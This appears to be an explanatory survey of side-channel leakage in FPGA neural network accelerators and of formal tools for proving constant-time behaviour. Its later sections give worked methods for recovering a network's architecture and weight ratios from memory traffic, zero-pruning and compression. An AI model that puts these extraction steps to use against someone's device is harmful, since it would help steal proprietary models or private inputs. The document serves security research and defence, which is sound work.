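# Side-channel leakage and constant-time countermeasures in neural network accelerators on FPGAs

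## How an FPGA accelerator runs a neural network, and what an observer can see

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip with logic and wiring that engineers configure after manufacture. Engineers often use FPGAs to build neural network accelerators, which are circuits that run a trained network faster, or with less energy, than a general-purpose processor. An accelerator's running time, memory traffic, power use or electromagnetic radiation is a side channel if it carries information about a secret. Someone who records a side channel may learn the secret without finding a flaw in the software.

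Side-channel attacks were first studied in cryptography, where Paul Kocher published a timing attack on several encryption schemes in 1996 and attacks through power consumption soon followed. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have looked for physical side channels in neural network accelerators only in the last decade. Much of the vocabulary and most of the defences come from cryptography, and how well they apply to an accelerator depends on how it computes.

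### The parts of an FPGA

Most of an FPGA is a grid of small logic blocks with programmable wiring between them. The basic element is the lookup table, a tiny memory that stores a logic function's output for every combination of inputs. A table with *n* input bits can therefore implement any Boolean function of those bits (*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures*, 2025). A six-input table stores 64 bits. Next to the lookup tables are flip-flops, each of which stores one bit and updates only on a clock tick. *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (Forcha, Kajekusumadhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a logic block from AMD, one of the two large vendors, contains eight six-input lookup tables and sixteen flip-flops.

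Multipliers built from lookup tables grow quickly as the numbers get wider, so modern FPGAs also include dedicated multipliers called DSP blocks. According to *Implementation of high-performance, sub-microsecond deep neural networks on FPGAs for trigger applications* (2019), the DSP mode that matters most for neural networks on AMD's UltraScale+ chips computes *w·i + b*, with up to 18 bits for *w*, 27 for *i* and 48 for *b*. These chips also have on-chip memory, called block RAM, in units of 36 kibibits (about 4.6 kilobytes). Data that does not fit there goes to separate memory chips (DRAM), and the connection to those chips is one place an observer can monitor.

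### Inference as arithmetic

Inference means running a trained network on a new input. The unit of work is the artificial neuron, which multiplies each input *x* by a trained weight *w*, adds the products and a constant *b* (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function φ:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A neuron with inputs 2, 5 and 1, weights 3, −1 and 4, and a bias of −2 computes the sum 6 − 5 + 4 − 2 = 3. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the output is 3. If the second weight were −2, the sum would be −2 and the output zero. Such zeros are frequent, and designers often skip the work they make unnecessary, which affects timing considerably.

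A layer is a set of neurons that work on the same data, and its outputs become the inputs of the next layer. If each of *m* inputs feeds each of *n* neurons, the layer has *mn* weights. Convolutional layers, the usual choice for images, slide a small set of weights across the picture and repeat the same multiply-and-add at each position. In hardware, a row of multipliers and a tree of adders compute the sum. The activation function can be just a lookup table. The open-source tool hls4ml, which converts trained networks into FPGA designs, stores the function's output for every possible input in such a table (*hls4ml*, 2025).

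Designers of FPGA accelerators usually reduce weights and intermediate values to eight bits or fewer. AMD's FINN tool can build networks that use one bit for each, so that multiplication becomes a single logic operation and needs no DSP block. An observer trying to recover a weight has 256 possible values to choose from if the weight has eight bits, but only two if it has one.

### A shared engine or a circuit for each layer

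*SIRA* (Umuroglu, Berganski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of laying out a network on an FPGA. A general engine runs every layer in turn on one array of multiply-and-add units. A dataflow accelerator gives each layer its own arithmetic units and memory, and streams data from one layer to the next.

The shared engine is often a systolic array, a grid of identical units that pass data to their neighbours at each clock tick. Google's TPU, a custom chip and not an FPGA, made the idea well known with a 256 by 256 grid that holds weights in place while the data flow past. Such an engine can run almost any network, but it has to store each layer's results before it starts the next. *Learning on Hardware*, a 2021 tutorial, describes how moving weights, inputs and outputs to and from external memory becomes the bottleneck. AMD's commercial engine, the Deep Learning Processor Unit (DPU),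 also works this way. AMD's *Hardware Architecture* describes a version that does its convolution arithmetic in special AI Engine blocks beside the programmable logic. In that version, external DRAM holds the instructions, input images, results and intermediate data, while on-chip memory buffers the weights.

The amount of data that crosses the bus also depends on the size of the network. On AMD's KV260 board, a DPU can reserve up to 17 on-chip banks of 256 kilobytes each for weights. The image-segmentation network in *Optimization of DNN-based HSI Segmentation FPGA-based SoC for ADS* (2025) has about 320,000 eight-bit parameters and would need only two of these banks.

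In a dataflow accelerator, each layer's circuit starts as soon as the previous layer begins to produce output. According to *FINN-R* (Blott, Preußer and colleagues, 2018), a dataflow design needs enough hardware for all its layers combined, while a shared engine needs only enough for the most demanding layer. Very large networks therefore tend to run on shared engines. FINN reduces the hardware needed by folding, in which one physical unit does the work of several neurons in turn. A layer of 64 neurons on 16 units needs four rounds. Real products also mix the two designs. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Missions* (Antunes and Podobas, 2025) notes that a dataflow accelerator may reuse units within a layer, and that a shared engine may run groups of layers as a pipeline.

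The layout largely determines which signals are easy to read. With a shared engine, the memory bus reveals the most. Lee and colleagues explain that the accelerator writes one layer's output to memory and reads it back as the next layer's input, so the switch from writing to reading an address range marks the boundary between layers, and the size of the range gives the size of the data. An observer can distinguish the weights because the accelerator only reads them. Since the layers run one after another, a power recording also divides into successive segments.

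A dataflow design that keeps its weights on the chip exposes far less on the bus. On two of the boards that Blott and colleagues used, images and results pass through memory that the FPGA shares with a processor, but the intermediate data need not leave the chip. *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026) points out that all layers in FINN accelerators are active at the same time, so a power recording shows their combined power consumption. This makes a single layer harder to isolate but does not remove its contribution. Folding is also visible in the recording because its rounds repeat at regular intervals.

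### What there is to steal

An accelerator holds three kinds of secret: the inputs, the weights and the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers, and how they connect). These often have different owners. For example, a hospital owns the scan it sends for analysis, while the company that trained the network owns the architecture and weights.

Anyone who wants to spy on the user will be interested in the network's inputs, but may not need the whole image. Lee and colleagues observe that the class a network assigns to a medical input can amount to a diagnosis, so the output needs the same protection as the input.

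A competitor would want the architecture, since finding a good one takes long experiments. Knowing it also helps an attacker recover the weights. Encryption algorithms are public, so an attacker who knows the input can work out what the circuit should compute for each guess of the key. Neural networks follow no standard algorithm, so an attacker who knows nothing about the design must first work out the layers, the number format and the order of operations.

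Producing the weights takes training data and computing time, and anyone who has both the weights and the architecture has a working copy of the product. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) warn of a privacy risk in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, because networks can retain traces of their training data and a thief can probe a stolen copy for them for as long as they like. Weights are also useful for sabotage, since some attacks that ruin a network's accuracy by flipping a few well-chosen bits require full knowledge of the weights.

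Weights are also the hardest of the three to recover. A network may have millions of parameters, whereas a cryptographic key has 128 or 256 bits. According to Meyers's reading of the literature, attackers can often recover architectures reliably, but weights remain much more difficult, particularly on highly parallel FPGA accelerators. Partial theft can still harm the owner, because a competitor with the right architecture and roughly the right weights can continue training from there.

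### Who is watching

The observer with the least access, such as a paying customer on the other side of a network, can only time the responses. These times reveal little about most accelerators, which usually follow a fixed schedule without conditional branches. Lee and colleagues note that on some microcontrollers, the time taken by ReLU and floating-point arithmetic depends on the data. A dedicated circuit finishes these operations in a fixed number of clock cycles, so the observer learns only coarse information, such as the total time for a layer or a whole network. Designs that skip zeros reveal more, because their run time varies with the number of zeros in the data. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack that used these timing differences to predict a network's classifications.

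An observer at the memory bus needs physical access to the board and equipment that can capture the traffic. Encryption by itself hides the contents of each transfer but not its address, direction or timing. If the memory is stacked in the same package as the processor, there is no exposed bus to probe, so some security analyses of GPUs treat such memory as trusted.

Measuring power or radiation also requires physical access to the device, with a probe on the supply or an antenna near the chip. This is a realistic worry for a camera or a drone, because a buyer can keep the device on a bench for as long as they like. They can also buy a second, nominally identical unit, run known networks on it, and learn what their traces (recordings of the signal over time) look like. Parallelism makes traces hard to interpret, because hundreds of multipliers may work on different data in the same clock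 cycle and the probe picks up their combined signal.

The last kind of observer runs a circuit or program on the same device and needs no physical access to the board. An operator can reconfigure one region of an FPGA while the rest keeps running, and researchers have long considered cloud services that would rent regions of a chip to different customers. The customers' circuits have no wires in common, but they share a power supply, so when one draws more current, the voltage dips slightly for the other. A customer can build a sensor for these dips from ordinary FPGA logic. Software can be enough if the system lets programs read its power use. The sensor works only if both customers' circuits are on the chip at the same time, so renting the whole FPGA to one customer at a time prevents this attack, though software on an attached processor might still make one possible.

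### What constant-time means

A circuit is constant-time if its run time and memory addresses do not depend on secret data. The run time can be any length, so an accelerator that takes three milliseconds for every image can qualify, while a faster one that takes between one and two milliseconds, and longer when there are fewer zeros, does not. Engineers can formalize this definition and prove that a given circuit meets it.

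A memory address that depends on secret data matters only if an observer can see it or it affects the run time. An hls4ml-style accelerator uses a secret number as the address when it looks up an entry in its activation table, but the table is inside the chip and every entry takes the same time to read. On a CPU with a shared cache, the same lookup could leak that number.

A claim that an accelerator is constant-time is also incomplete unless it names the data it covers. A shared engine that performs every multiplication on a fixed schedule is constant-time with respect to the inputs and the weights, because changing a pixel or a weight changes neither the clock count nor the list of addresses. Adding a layer changes both, because the network's architecture sets the schedule. An accelerator can therefore meet the definition for inputs and weights and still reveal the network's architecture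 to anyone observing the bus.

### Why power still depends on the data

Even a circuit with perfectly regular timing does not draw the same power for all data. A digital chip uses most of its data-dependent power when transistors switch between 0 and 1. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the standard formula for this dynamic power:

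P = α · C · V² · f

Here *C* is the electrical load that the circuit must charge, *V* is the supply voltage, *f* is the clock frequency, and α is the share of the circuit that switches. A constant-time design fixes which operations run in each clock cycle, but not α, which depends on how many bits change.

Suppose an eight-bit register (a row of eight flip-flops) holds the value 10110010 and changes to 11011001 at the next clock tick. Five bits differ between the two values. This number, called the Hamming distance, approximates the energy of the change. If the new value were 10110011 instead, only one bit would flip, but the change would happen at the same clock tick and the timing would be identical.

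The Hamming weight is the number of ones in a single value, which is 4 for 10110010 and 5 for 11011001. It is more convenient than the Hamming distance when an observer does not know the register's previous value. If the register held all zeros, the two measures are equal, because every one in the new value required a flip. Both measures are approximations because they treat all bits alike, whereas real wires differ in length and load, and a rise from 0 to 1 may use more energy than a fall from 1 to 0. The example above has three rises and two falls, which the Hamming distance counts equally.

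Suppose the register starts at zero and then receives the product of an input and a secret weight. If the input is 50 and the weight is 3, the product is 150, or 10010110 in binary, and four bits flip. If the weight is 5, the product is 250, or 11111010, and six bits flip. Someone who knows the input can therefore predict the power draw for each candidate weight and check which prediction best fits the measurement. One measurement will rarely identify the weight, because noise and the other multipliers also affect the power draw, so attackers repeat the comparison over many inputs, which can work even if the accelerator is constant-time.

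The table sets out the main routes to each secret.

| Secret | Channel | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Run time, if the design skips zeros | Ability to time responses |
| Inputs and outputs | Power or radiation | Probe at the board, or a sensor circuit on the same FPGA |
| Architecture | Addresses and timing of memory transfers | Probe on the memory bus |
| Architecture | Power or radiation over a whole inference | Probe at the board, or a sensor circuit on the same FPGA |
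| Weights | Power or radiation, compared with predictions for each guess | Probe at the board, plus knowledge of the inputs and architecture |

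## Proving that a circuit's timing does not depend on secret data

Watching a circuit run once cannot establish that it is constant-time, because the question is whether a different secret would have produced different timing. Formal verification, which means proving a property mathematically for all possible inputs, therefore compares runs in pairs. The two runs start in the same state and receive the same public data, but their secrets differ. The circuit is constant-time if an observer sees the same sequence of events in both, for every such pair A and B:

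public(A) = public(B) ⇒ events(A) = events(B)

The observable events include the cycle in which each result appears, the addresses on the memory bus, and handshakes, which are signals two circuits exchange when data are ready. They do not include the results themselves, because an observer who could read those would have little need for the timing.

*SecIC3* (Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to check this property, called self-composition. An engineer joins two copies of the circuit, gives both the same public inputs and lets the secret inputs differ. A model checker then searches for a reachable state in which the copies' observable outputs differ. If it finds one, it returns the two runs as a counterexample. If it proves that no such state exists, the property holds for all inputs and for runs of any length.

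### The answer depends on what is secret

The same circuit can pass or fail depending on which data the engineer labels secret. Consider a convolutional layer that applies 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three channels. The filters move one pixel at a time, and padding at the edges keeps the output the same size as the image. The layer needs

3 × 3 × 3 × 64 × 224 × 224 = 86,704,128 multiplications.

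An engine with 1,024 multipliers, all busy in every cycle, finishes the layer in 84,672 cycles. A real engine would take somewhat longer because it also waits for data, but the cycle count does not depend on the values of the pixels or the weights, so a black square takes as long as a photograph. The layer is therefore constant-time if only the image and the weights are secret.

If the filter size is also secret, the layer fails, because two runs that differ only in filter size produce different events. A 5 by 5 filter, for example, needs 235,200 cycles. An observer who knows everything else about the layer can work out the filter size from the cycle count. If the observer doesn't know the number of filters, the count is ambiguous, because a layer with 1,600 filters of 1 by 1 pixel would also take 235,200 cycles. An observer who could also see memory addresses would be able to distinguish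 the two layers, since 1,600 output channels fill 25 times as much memory as 64.

If the designer adds ideal zero-skipping to the 3 by 3 layer, multiplications by zero take no time. An image that makes 40% of the multiplications unnecessary then takes about 50,803 cycles, or 254 microseconds at 200 MHz, and one that makes 60% unnecessary takes about 33,869 cycles, or 169 microseconds. The layer now fails even if the image is the only secret, and researchers have measured such differences on real accelerators. If the circuit skipped only zero weights, every image would again take the same time, but that time would depend on the weights.

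### Which operations can branch on data

In *PRIVADO*, Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018) examined which common neural network operations access memory differently for different inputs. They studied software running on a CPU inside an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area whose contents the operating system cannot read, although it can observe some of the addresses the program uses. They treated the network's architecture as public.

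Convolutional and fully connected layers consist of matrix multiplications, which follow the same steps whatever the numbers are. Batch normalisation (rescaling values by averages from training), mean-pooling (replacing each small window of an image with its average), and the sigmoid and tanh activation functions also have fixed access patterns.

The exceptions are operations that compare values. ReLU checks whether a number is negative, max-pooling finds the largest value in a window, and the final step of a classifier picks the class with the highest score. In Torch, the software library that Grover and colleagues used, ReLU wrote to memory only when it replaced a value, so the addresses revealed which neurons were active. They trained a simple classifier on these patterns from 10,000 images. It predicted the class of an encrypted image with 97% accuracy for handwritten digits and 71% for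 small colour photographs, while the networks themselves were 99% and 79% accurate. These figures are for an attacker who can see the complete list of addresses.

Every branch that Grover and colleagues inspected either assigns one value or does nothing, so they could automatically replace the branches with a processor instruction that takes the same steps in both cases. The protected software was 17% slower on average across 11 networks.

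ElAtali, Jekel and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Oblivious ML Accelerators using Hardware Security Extensions*, point out that accelerators usually compute ReLU in plain logic, so a dedicated circuit has no data-dependent branch to remove. Max-pooling can work the same way, with comparators that always run and a selector that passes on the larger value. Timing leaks information again if the designer compresses the zeros that ReLU produces before writing them to memory, because the number of transfers then depends on the data.

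Sorting needs more care because many sorting algorithms use the result of one comparison to choose the next. Some neural networks sort to rank candidate answers, such as the possible objects in a picture. A sorting network avoids this dependence by making a fixed list of comparisons in a fixed order, though it usually makes more of them. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) uses sorting with fixed access patterns in a system that trains neural networks on CPUs. It also handles adaptive sparsification, in which the input determines which neurons the program computes. Without protection, the addresses of those neurons' weights reveal information about the input.

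### Iodine and Xenon

Engineers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog, and FPGA tools translate the description into a configuration for the chip. Verification tools analyze this description, so they can find a timing leak before engineers configure the chip.

Unlike an ordinary program, a circuit never stops and often works on several inputs at once, so it is not obvious when to start and stop timing it. *IODINE* (Gleissenthall, Stefan and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool, Iodine, that tracks which cycles' inputs influenced each value. The tool marks the inputs that arrive in one arbitrary cycle and follows the mark through two runs. If the mark reaches an output in a given cycle in one run but not in the other, the timing depends on the data.

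Iodine, a tool for verifying that hardware runs in constant time, marks an input and compares when it affects the output in two runs. The Iodine paper illustrates this with a floating-point multiplier that has a shortcut for multiplying by zero. If one operand is zero, the output comes from the shortcut, and the slow path's result never reaches it. If both operands are one, the marked input emerges from the slow path several cycles later, so the two runs differ. The multiplier also has a setting that disables the shortcut, which makes the runs match. Iodine accepts circuits that branch on secrets as long as both branches take the same amount of time.

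Gleissenthall and colleagues checked seven open-source designs in about 21 seconds in total. Two processors, an arithmetic unit, a hashing core and a floating-point unit passed. Another floating-point unit failed because its divider had a shortcut for special values. An RSA encryption core also failed because it performed an extra multiplication for each 1 in the secret exponent, a well-known leak that can expose the key.

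Most of the designs that passed Iodine's check needed assumptions, for example that both runs of a processor execute the same instructions. The user writes these assumptions by hand, and a wrong one can let a leaky circuit pass. Iodine also requires a single clock with a fixed rate. The largest design tested had fewer than 1,200 lines of code.

*Solver-Aided Constant-Time Circuit Verification* (Kıcı, Gleissenthall and colleagues, 2021) presents Xenon, a successor to Iodine that helps the user find the assumptions that a proof needs. When a check fails, Xenon locates the earliest point where the timing diverges and suggests signals that the user could declare public. Users accepted 82% of its suggestions on average. For one processor, finding the assumptions took several days with Iodine and several minutes with Xenon. The user still has to judge the suggestions, because on an accelerator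 that skips zeros, a user could obtain a proof by declaring public the signal that indicates a zero, even though that signal is the leak.

Xenon also analyses each type of module once and reuses the result wherever that module appears. An AES encryption core had only ten modules, but they appeared 789 times, and writing out every copy produced 135,194 lines. Checking the expanded version took six hours, compared with three seconds using the reusable summaries. A systolic array also consists of many copies of one small unit, so the technique should suit it well, but Kıcı and colleagues did not test one. The largest design they tested was SCARV, an 8,468-line processor that its designers had hardened against side channels. Xenon verified it after 34 rounds of suggestions over about three hours.

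### UPEC-DIT and larger circuits

*A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (Deutschmann, Müller and colleagues, 2023) presents UPEC-DIT, a method for checking a large circuit one clock cycle at a time. It separates control signals, such as counters and handshakes, from data signals, such as operands and intermediate results. The check starts with two copies of the circuit whose control signals all match but whose data registers may hold any values, and tests whether the control signals must still match in the next cycle. The engineer separately proves that they match after a reset. If both proofs succeed, the control signals match in every later cycle by induction.

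At first, the engineer treats every register as control. The model checker finds registers that can differ between the copies. The engineer decides which of these hold legitimate data, moves them to the data group, and repeats the check. Putting a control register in the data group by mistake cannot produce a false proof, because any leak through it would still reach a control output and make the check fail. In a core for the SHA-512 hash function, only five of 37 state signals remained as control at the end. Deutschmann and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can complete such a proof in less than an hour.

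Multiplication is normally difficult for formal tools, but it caused no trouble here because UPEC-DIT tracks differences between the two copies without needing to calculate the products. This matters for neural network accelerators, which consist largely of multipliers.

The hashing and AES cores passed. An RSA core, two division units and a shifter failed. The shifter moves numbers by one bit per cycle, so larger shifts take longer. Ibex, an extensively verified open-source processor, had a subtler violation. Even in a mode that is supposed to make timing independent of data, it split a memory access into two requests if the address was misaligned. Memory that hides its addresses would not help, because the number of requests would still differ. The developers refined their documentation and agreed to consider a fix.

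| Tool | Designs checked | Violations found | Largest design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine | Seven processors, arithmetic units and cryptographic cores | Floating-point divider, RSA core | 1,182 lines |
| Xenon | The same seven, an AES core and SCARV | The same two | 8,468 lines |
| UPEC-DIT | Nine arithmetic and cryptographic units, five processors | RSA core, dividers, shifter, misaligned accesses in Ibex | CVA6, a processor with about 683,000 bits of state |

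BOOM, another of the five processors, executes instructions out of order to save time. Some proofs that followed data through it over several cycles took more than 20 hours. The one-cycle method took five seconds on a simplified model. Deutschmann and colleagues had reduced this model from over 500,000 bits of state to about 47,000 by removing complex parts and comparing only the signals that entered them. Integer addition and multiplication passed, but division, square roots and branches did not.

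Later tools have automated more of the work. The method in *H-Houdini* verified every size of BOOM mostly automatically, in about seven minutes at the fastest. In *Interplay of Efficient Model Checking and Secure Processor Design*, Dong, Wang and colleagues also proved the property for the largest version, provided that the processor runs only instructions from a safe set. They found that much of the work done by standard model checkers is wasted. After an hour on the smallest BOOM, over 70% of the intermediate facts one checker had derived concerned the processor's ordinary operation, and most of these did not help to prove that timing is independent of secrets. Tan and colleagues still consider formal security verification too limited for real-world designs, although their own changes to a model checker made some proofs up to 49 times faster.

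### Neural network accelerators

A literature search found no neural network accelerator verified in this way. The published examples are processors, arithmetic units and cryptographic cores. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) reports that constant-time methods have received comparatively little attention in neural network inference, and its own methods are for software on an ARM microcontroller.

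The closest case is Dolma, an extension that ElAtali and colleagues built for Gemmini, an open-source accelerator with a systolic array. Dolma tags each row of secret data and gives the same tag to any result that depends on that row. The attached processor then blocks software from using tagged data as an address or to decide a branch. On an FPGA running the image classifier ResNet-50, the largest configuration was 4.4% slower than the unprotected version and used an estimated 16.5% more power.

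ElAtali and colleagues give a machine-checked proof for an abstract model that treats the accelerator as a function from input words to output words. The proof does not cover the timing of the actual circuit. For that, they rely on their analysis of Gemmini, which has no data-dependent control flow and whose array delivers each row after a constant number of cycles. They warn that an accelerator with zero-skipping would have to disable that feature for secret data. Their reasoning is plausible for a systolic array, but it does not prove that the circuit's timing is independent of secret data, and the developers of Ibex also had good reasons to trust their constant-time mode.

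In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated access control in one module of NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator, but did not study timing. In their test, 30 of 31 requests reached other parts of the accelerator without a check of the sender's privileges.

A proof is probably missing more because few people have attempted one than because of a technical barrier. An accelerator with a fixed schedule does not reorder instructions, which is what makes BOOM difficult to verify, and most of its state is data that UPEC-DIT can leave arbitrary. Its memory interface would need more attention, because the accelerator stalls when data arrive late and the model has to specify what can cause the delay.

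### What a timing proof leaves out

These proofs cover clock cycles and the signals in the circuit model, but not power consumption. Proofs about masked circuits, which split secrets into random shares, address power consumption with a different model of what an observer can measure.

A circuit's running time in seconds can vary even if the number of cycles does not. Some chips lower their clock frequency when they draw too much power. Power depends on the data, so two images that both take 84,672 cycles could take different amounts of time. A fixed clock avoids this, and Iodine assumes one.

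Memory chips are usually outside the model too. *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (2026) tests the Ibex, BOOM and Rocket processors for constant-time execution without modelling memory. An engineer verifying an accelerator would typically assume that the memory responds at the same times in both runs. That assumption could fail if the memory also serves another circuit whose traffic depends on the same secret.

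## Experiments on timing and memory traffic

Even an accelerator that is constant-time for its inputs and weights can reveal the network's architecture on the memory bus. Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) worked out how much of a convolutional network an observer can reconstruct from the traffic between an accelerator and its external memory. The observer feeds images to the accelerator, sees the address, direction and timing of every transfer, and knows how long each layer takes. Encrypting the memory does not prevent the reconstruction.

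### From addresses to layers

The boundary between two layers appears in the memory traffic as a read-after-write dependence, in which the accelerator reads addresses that it wrote earlier. These dependences can also reveal a bypass, which some networks use to carry a layer's output past the layers that follow and add it back in later. If the accelerator does this addition as a separate step, it reads addresses that it wrote several layers earlier, so the observer can tell which layers the bypass connects.

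Counting the addresses in each range gives the amount of data but not its shape. Suppose a layer has a square input *W* pixels wide with *D* channels, an output *W′* pixels wide with *D′* channels, and filters *F* pixels wide. The observer can count three quantities:

input values = W² · D

output values = W′² · D′

weights = F² · D · D′

The widths must also fit together. If the filter moves *S* pixels at a time and the layer adds *P* pixels of padding at each edge, then

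W′ = (W − F + 2P) / S + 1

Pooling may shrink the output further. All these numbers must be integers, which rules out most combinations. The observer supplied the image and so knows *W* and *D* for the first layer, and each layer's output is the input of the next. A layer's run time also indicates roughly how many multiplications it contains.

Several combinations can still fit the measurements, as in the second layer of AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier. This layer has 614,400 weights and writes 43,264 values to memory. In the real network, 256 filters of 5 by 5 pixels produce an output that pooling reduces to 13 by 13. But 64 filters of 10 by 10 pixels, with no pooling and an output of 26 by 26, give the same two totals. The number of multiplications differs by only about 8% (448 million against 415 million), so timing does not clearly distinguish them. Each version leads to a different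 but equally consistent third layer. Hua and colleagues also found two possible versions of the first layer and six of the fifth, which makes 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 candidates for the whole network.

An attacker can choose among the 24 candidate networks by training them and comparing their accuracy. On a standard image dataset, the candidates reached between 46.5% and 58.8%, and the original reached 57.3%. Three incorrect candidates did better than the original, so any of them would serve a competitor who only wants a good architecture, but an attacker who wants to recover the weights needs the correct architecture.

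SqueezeNet, a more compact classifier, has many more possible configurations. It has an ordinary convolutional layer at each end and eight "fire modules" in between, each combining three small convolutions. Hua and colleagues found nine possible configurations for the first layer, 12 for a fire module and two for the last layer, with 329 valid combinations. Designers usually build large networks by repeating a module. If all eight fire modules are identical, only one configuration of the module and the last layer fits, which leaves nine candidates. After three passes through the training data, compared with about 70 for the original network, the candidates' accuracies differed enough to discard the poor ones.

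The reduction from 329 to nine depends on an assumption about how people design networks. It is correct for SqueezeNet but could fail for an architecture in which an automated search chose each layer separately.

On-chip buffers are often too small for a whole layer, so an accelerator uses nested loops to fetch the data in blocks, called tiles. Tiling adds regular patterns, so it may not hide the layer's dimensions. In *SparseLock*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2023) applied a Fourier transform, which picks out repeating patterns, to the sequence of tiles in the first layer of the image classifier VGG-16. The result had three peaks, which matched the sizes of the three loops.

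### Weights from missing writes

Some accelerators save bandwidth by not writing ReLU's zero outputs to external memory. Hua and colleagues showed that this optimisation, dynamic zero pruning, leaks information about the weights to an observer who can see only the writes.

Suppose the observer sends an image that is black except for one pixel with brightness *x*. A neuron with weight *w* for this pixel and bias *b* computes *wx + b*. If *w* is 3 and *b* is −60, the output is zero as long as *x* is 20 or less. At 21 it becomes positive and the accelerator writes one more value. From the brightness at which this extra write appears, the observer can infer that 20*w* + *b* is about zero, so *w/b* is about −1/20. If the extra write for another pixel of the same neuron appears just above 12, that pixel's weight is about −1/12 of the bias, or 5/3 of the first weight.

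The observer learns ratios rather than the weights themselves. Some weights also produce no crossing, because they have the same sign as the bias or are too small to outweigh it. Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021), in *Leaky Nets*, applied the same idea to microcontrollers and recovered such weights by holding a second input at a high value, which shifts the starting point of the sum. They also point out that the attacker does not need to know the scale factor. With ReLU, multiplying all of a layer's weights and biases by the same positive number scales its outputs but does not change which class scores highest.

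The weights leak because the accelerator prunes zeros to save bandwidth. An accelerator that writes every value, including zeros, makes the same number of writes on both sides of the zero crossing, so its bus traffic reveals its architecture but not its weights.

### Traffic inside the accelerator

The observer in these experiments sees only data that leave the chip. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) assumes an observer who sees much more and can count the transfers between the accelerator's main buffer and its multiply-and-add units in each clock cycle. This observer also knows the accelerator's design and the size of the input image.

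The word "dataflow" in their title means something different than it does for FINN. Their accelerators run one layer at a time on a shared grid of units, and "dataflow" refers to which data stay in place. Each unit in a weight-stationary design keeps a weight and applies it to many inputs, while each unit in an output-stationary design keeps a running sum until an output value is complete.

Weerasena and Mishra simulated three sizes of each design, with between 16 and 240 units, and ran LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and the object detector YOLOv2 on them. They repeated each experiment ten times and recovered the exact architecture every time. They compare this with the results of Hua and colleagues, who narrowed LeNet to six candidate architectures and AlexNet to 24.

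The second layer of AlexNet shows why the extra detail helps. In a weight-stationary design, each weight leaves the buffer once, so the observer again counts 614,400 weights. The input has 96 channels, so the filter width squared times the number of filters must be 6,400. Nine combinations of width and number satisfy this with filters wider than one pixel, including the two that Hua and colleagues could not distinguish.

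The cycle-by-cycle counts then eliminate every candidate filter size except 5 by 5. The simulated accelerator has four groups of 12 units and reads 40 weights in the first cycle, so ten units in each group are busy. It always assigns complete filter rows to a group, which excludes widths of four and eight pixels because neither divides ten. Two new input values arrive in the second cycle, which indicates how far the filter has moved. The time until the reading pattern repeats shows that the output is 27 pixels wide. A filter 10 pixels wide would then need 17.5 pixels of padding, which is impossible. The wider filters are excluded for the same reason, and a filter 2 pixels wide would have to move by a fraction of a pixel. The observer needs detailed counts for only 27 of the layer's 11.2 million cycles.

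Output-stationary designs reveal the filter size even more directly. The running sum for each output value uses one weight per cycle, so the delay in cycles before the first output equals the number of weights in a filter. In AlexNet's first layer, the delay is 363 cycles. The image has three channels, so each channel of the filter has 121 weights, and the filter is 11 by 11.

Weerasena and Mishra also built two of the weight-stationary designs on a small Lattice FPGA and obtained the same results. They collected the counts by adding two monitoring circuits to the accelerator. The experiment confirms that the counts determine the architecture, but not that an outsider could obtain them. An outsider would have to tamper with the design before someone loads it onto the chip, probe wires inside the chip, or take over software that can read the accelerator's performance counters. All three are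 much harder than attaching a probe to a memory bus on the board.

The exact results also depend on Weerasena and Mishra's assumptions that ReLU is the accelerator's only activation function and that pooling windows are small and unpadded. Their method does not work directly on sparse networks, in which many weights are zero.

Both methods need the layers to take turns, which they do not do in a FINN-style accelerator. Neither study tested such a design.

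### Sparse accelerators and the boundary effect

Developers often prune a network by setting its least important weights to zero. A sparse accelerator stores and transfers only the non-zero values, in compressed form, so the volume of traffic no longer matches the size of the layer. A layer with 614,400 weights might need only a tenth of the usual transfers, and an observer who does not know the proportion of zeros cannot calculate the layer's dimensions from the traffic.

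HuffDuff, an attack from 2023, extracts the filter size from the compression itself. Shrivastava and Sarangi explain that it uses the boundary effect, which arises because a filter near the edge of an image partly hangs over it. In one dimension, for an image of *n* pixels and a filter of 2*k* + 1 weights centred on pixel *a*, the number of products in the sum is

- a + k near the left edge (a from 1 to k)
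- n − a + k + 1 near the right edge (a from n − k to n)
- 2k + 1 everywhere else

The observer sends an image in which one pixel is 1 and all the others are 0, then moves that pixel across the image. An output value is non-zero only if a non-zero weight lies over the bright pixel. The number of non-zero outputs therefore grows as the pixel moves away from the edge, until every weight in the filter can lie over it. The compressed output grows too, and the observer can see its size even if the accelerator encrypts the data. The following table gives the counts for four small filters, ignoring the bias and the activation function.

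| Filter | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weights | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 weights | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 weights | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 weights, middle one zero | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Pruning the middle weight lowers every count in the last row by one, but the count still levels off at the third pixel, as it does for the full five-weight filter. A zero at the end of the filter would confuse an observer more, because the count would level off too early at one edge of the image. The observer could then compare the two edges.

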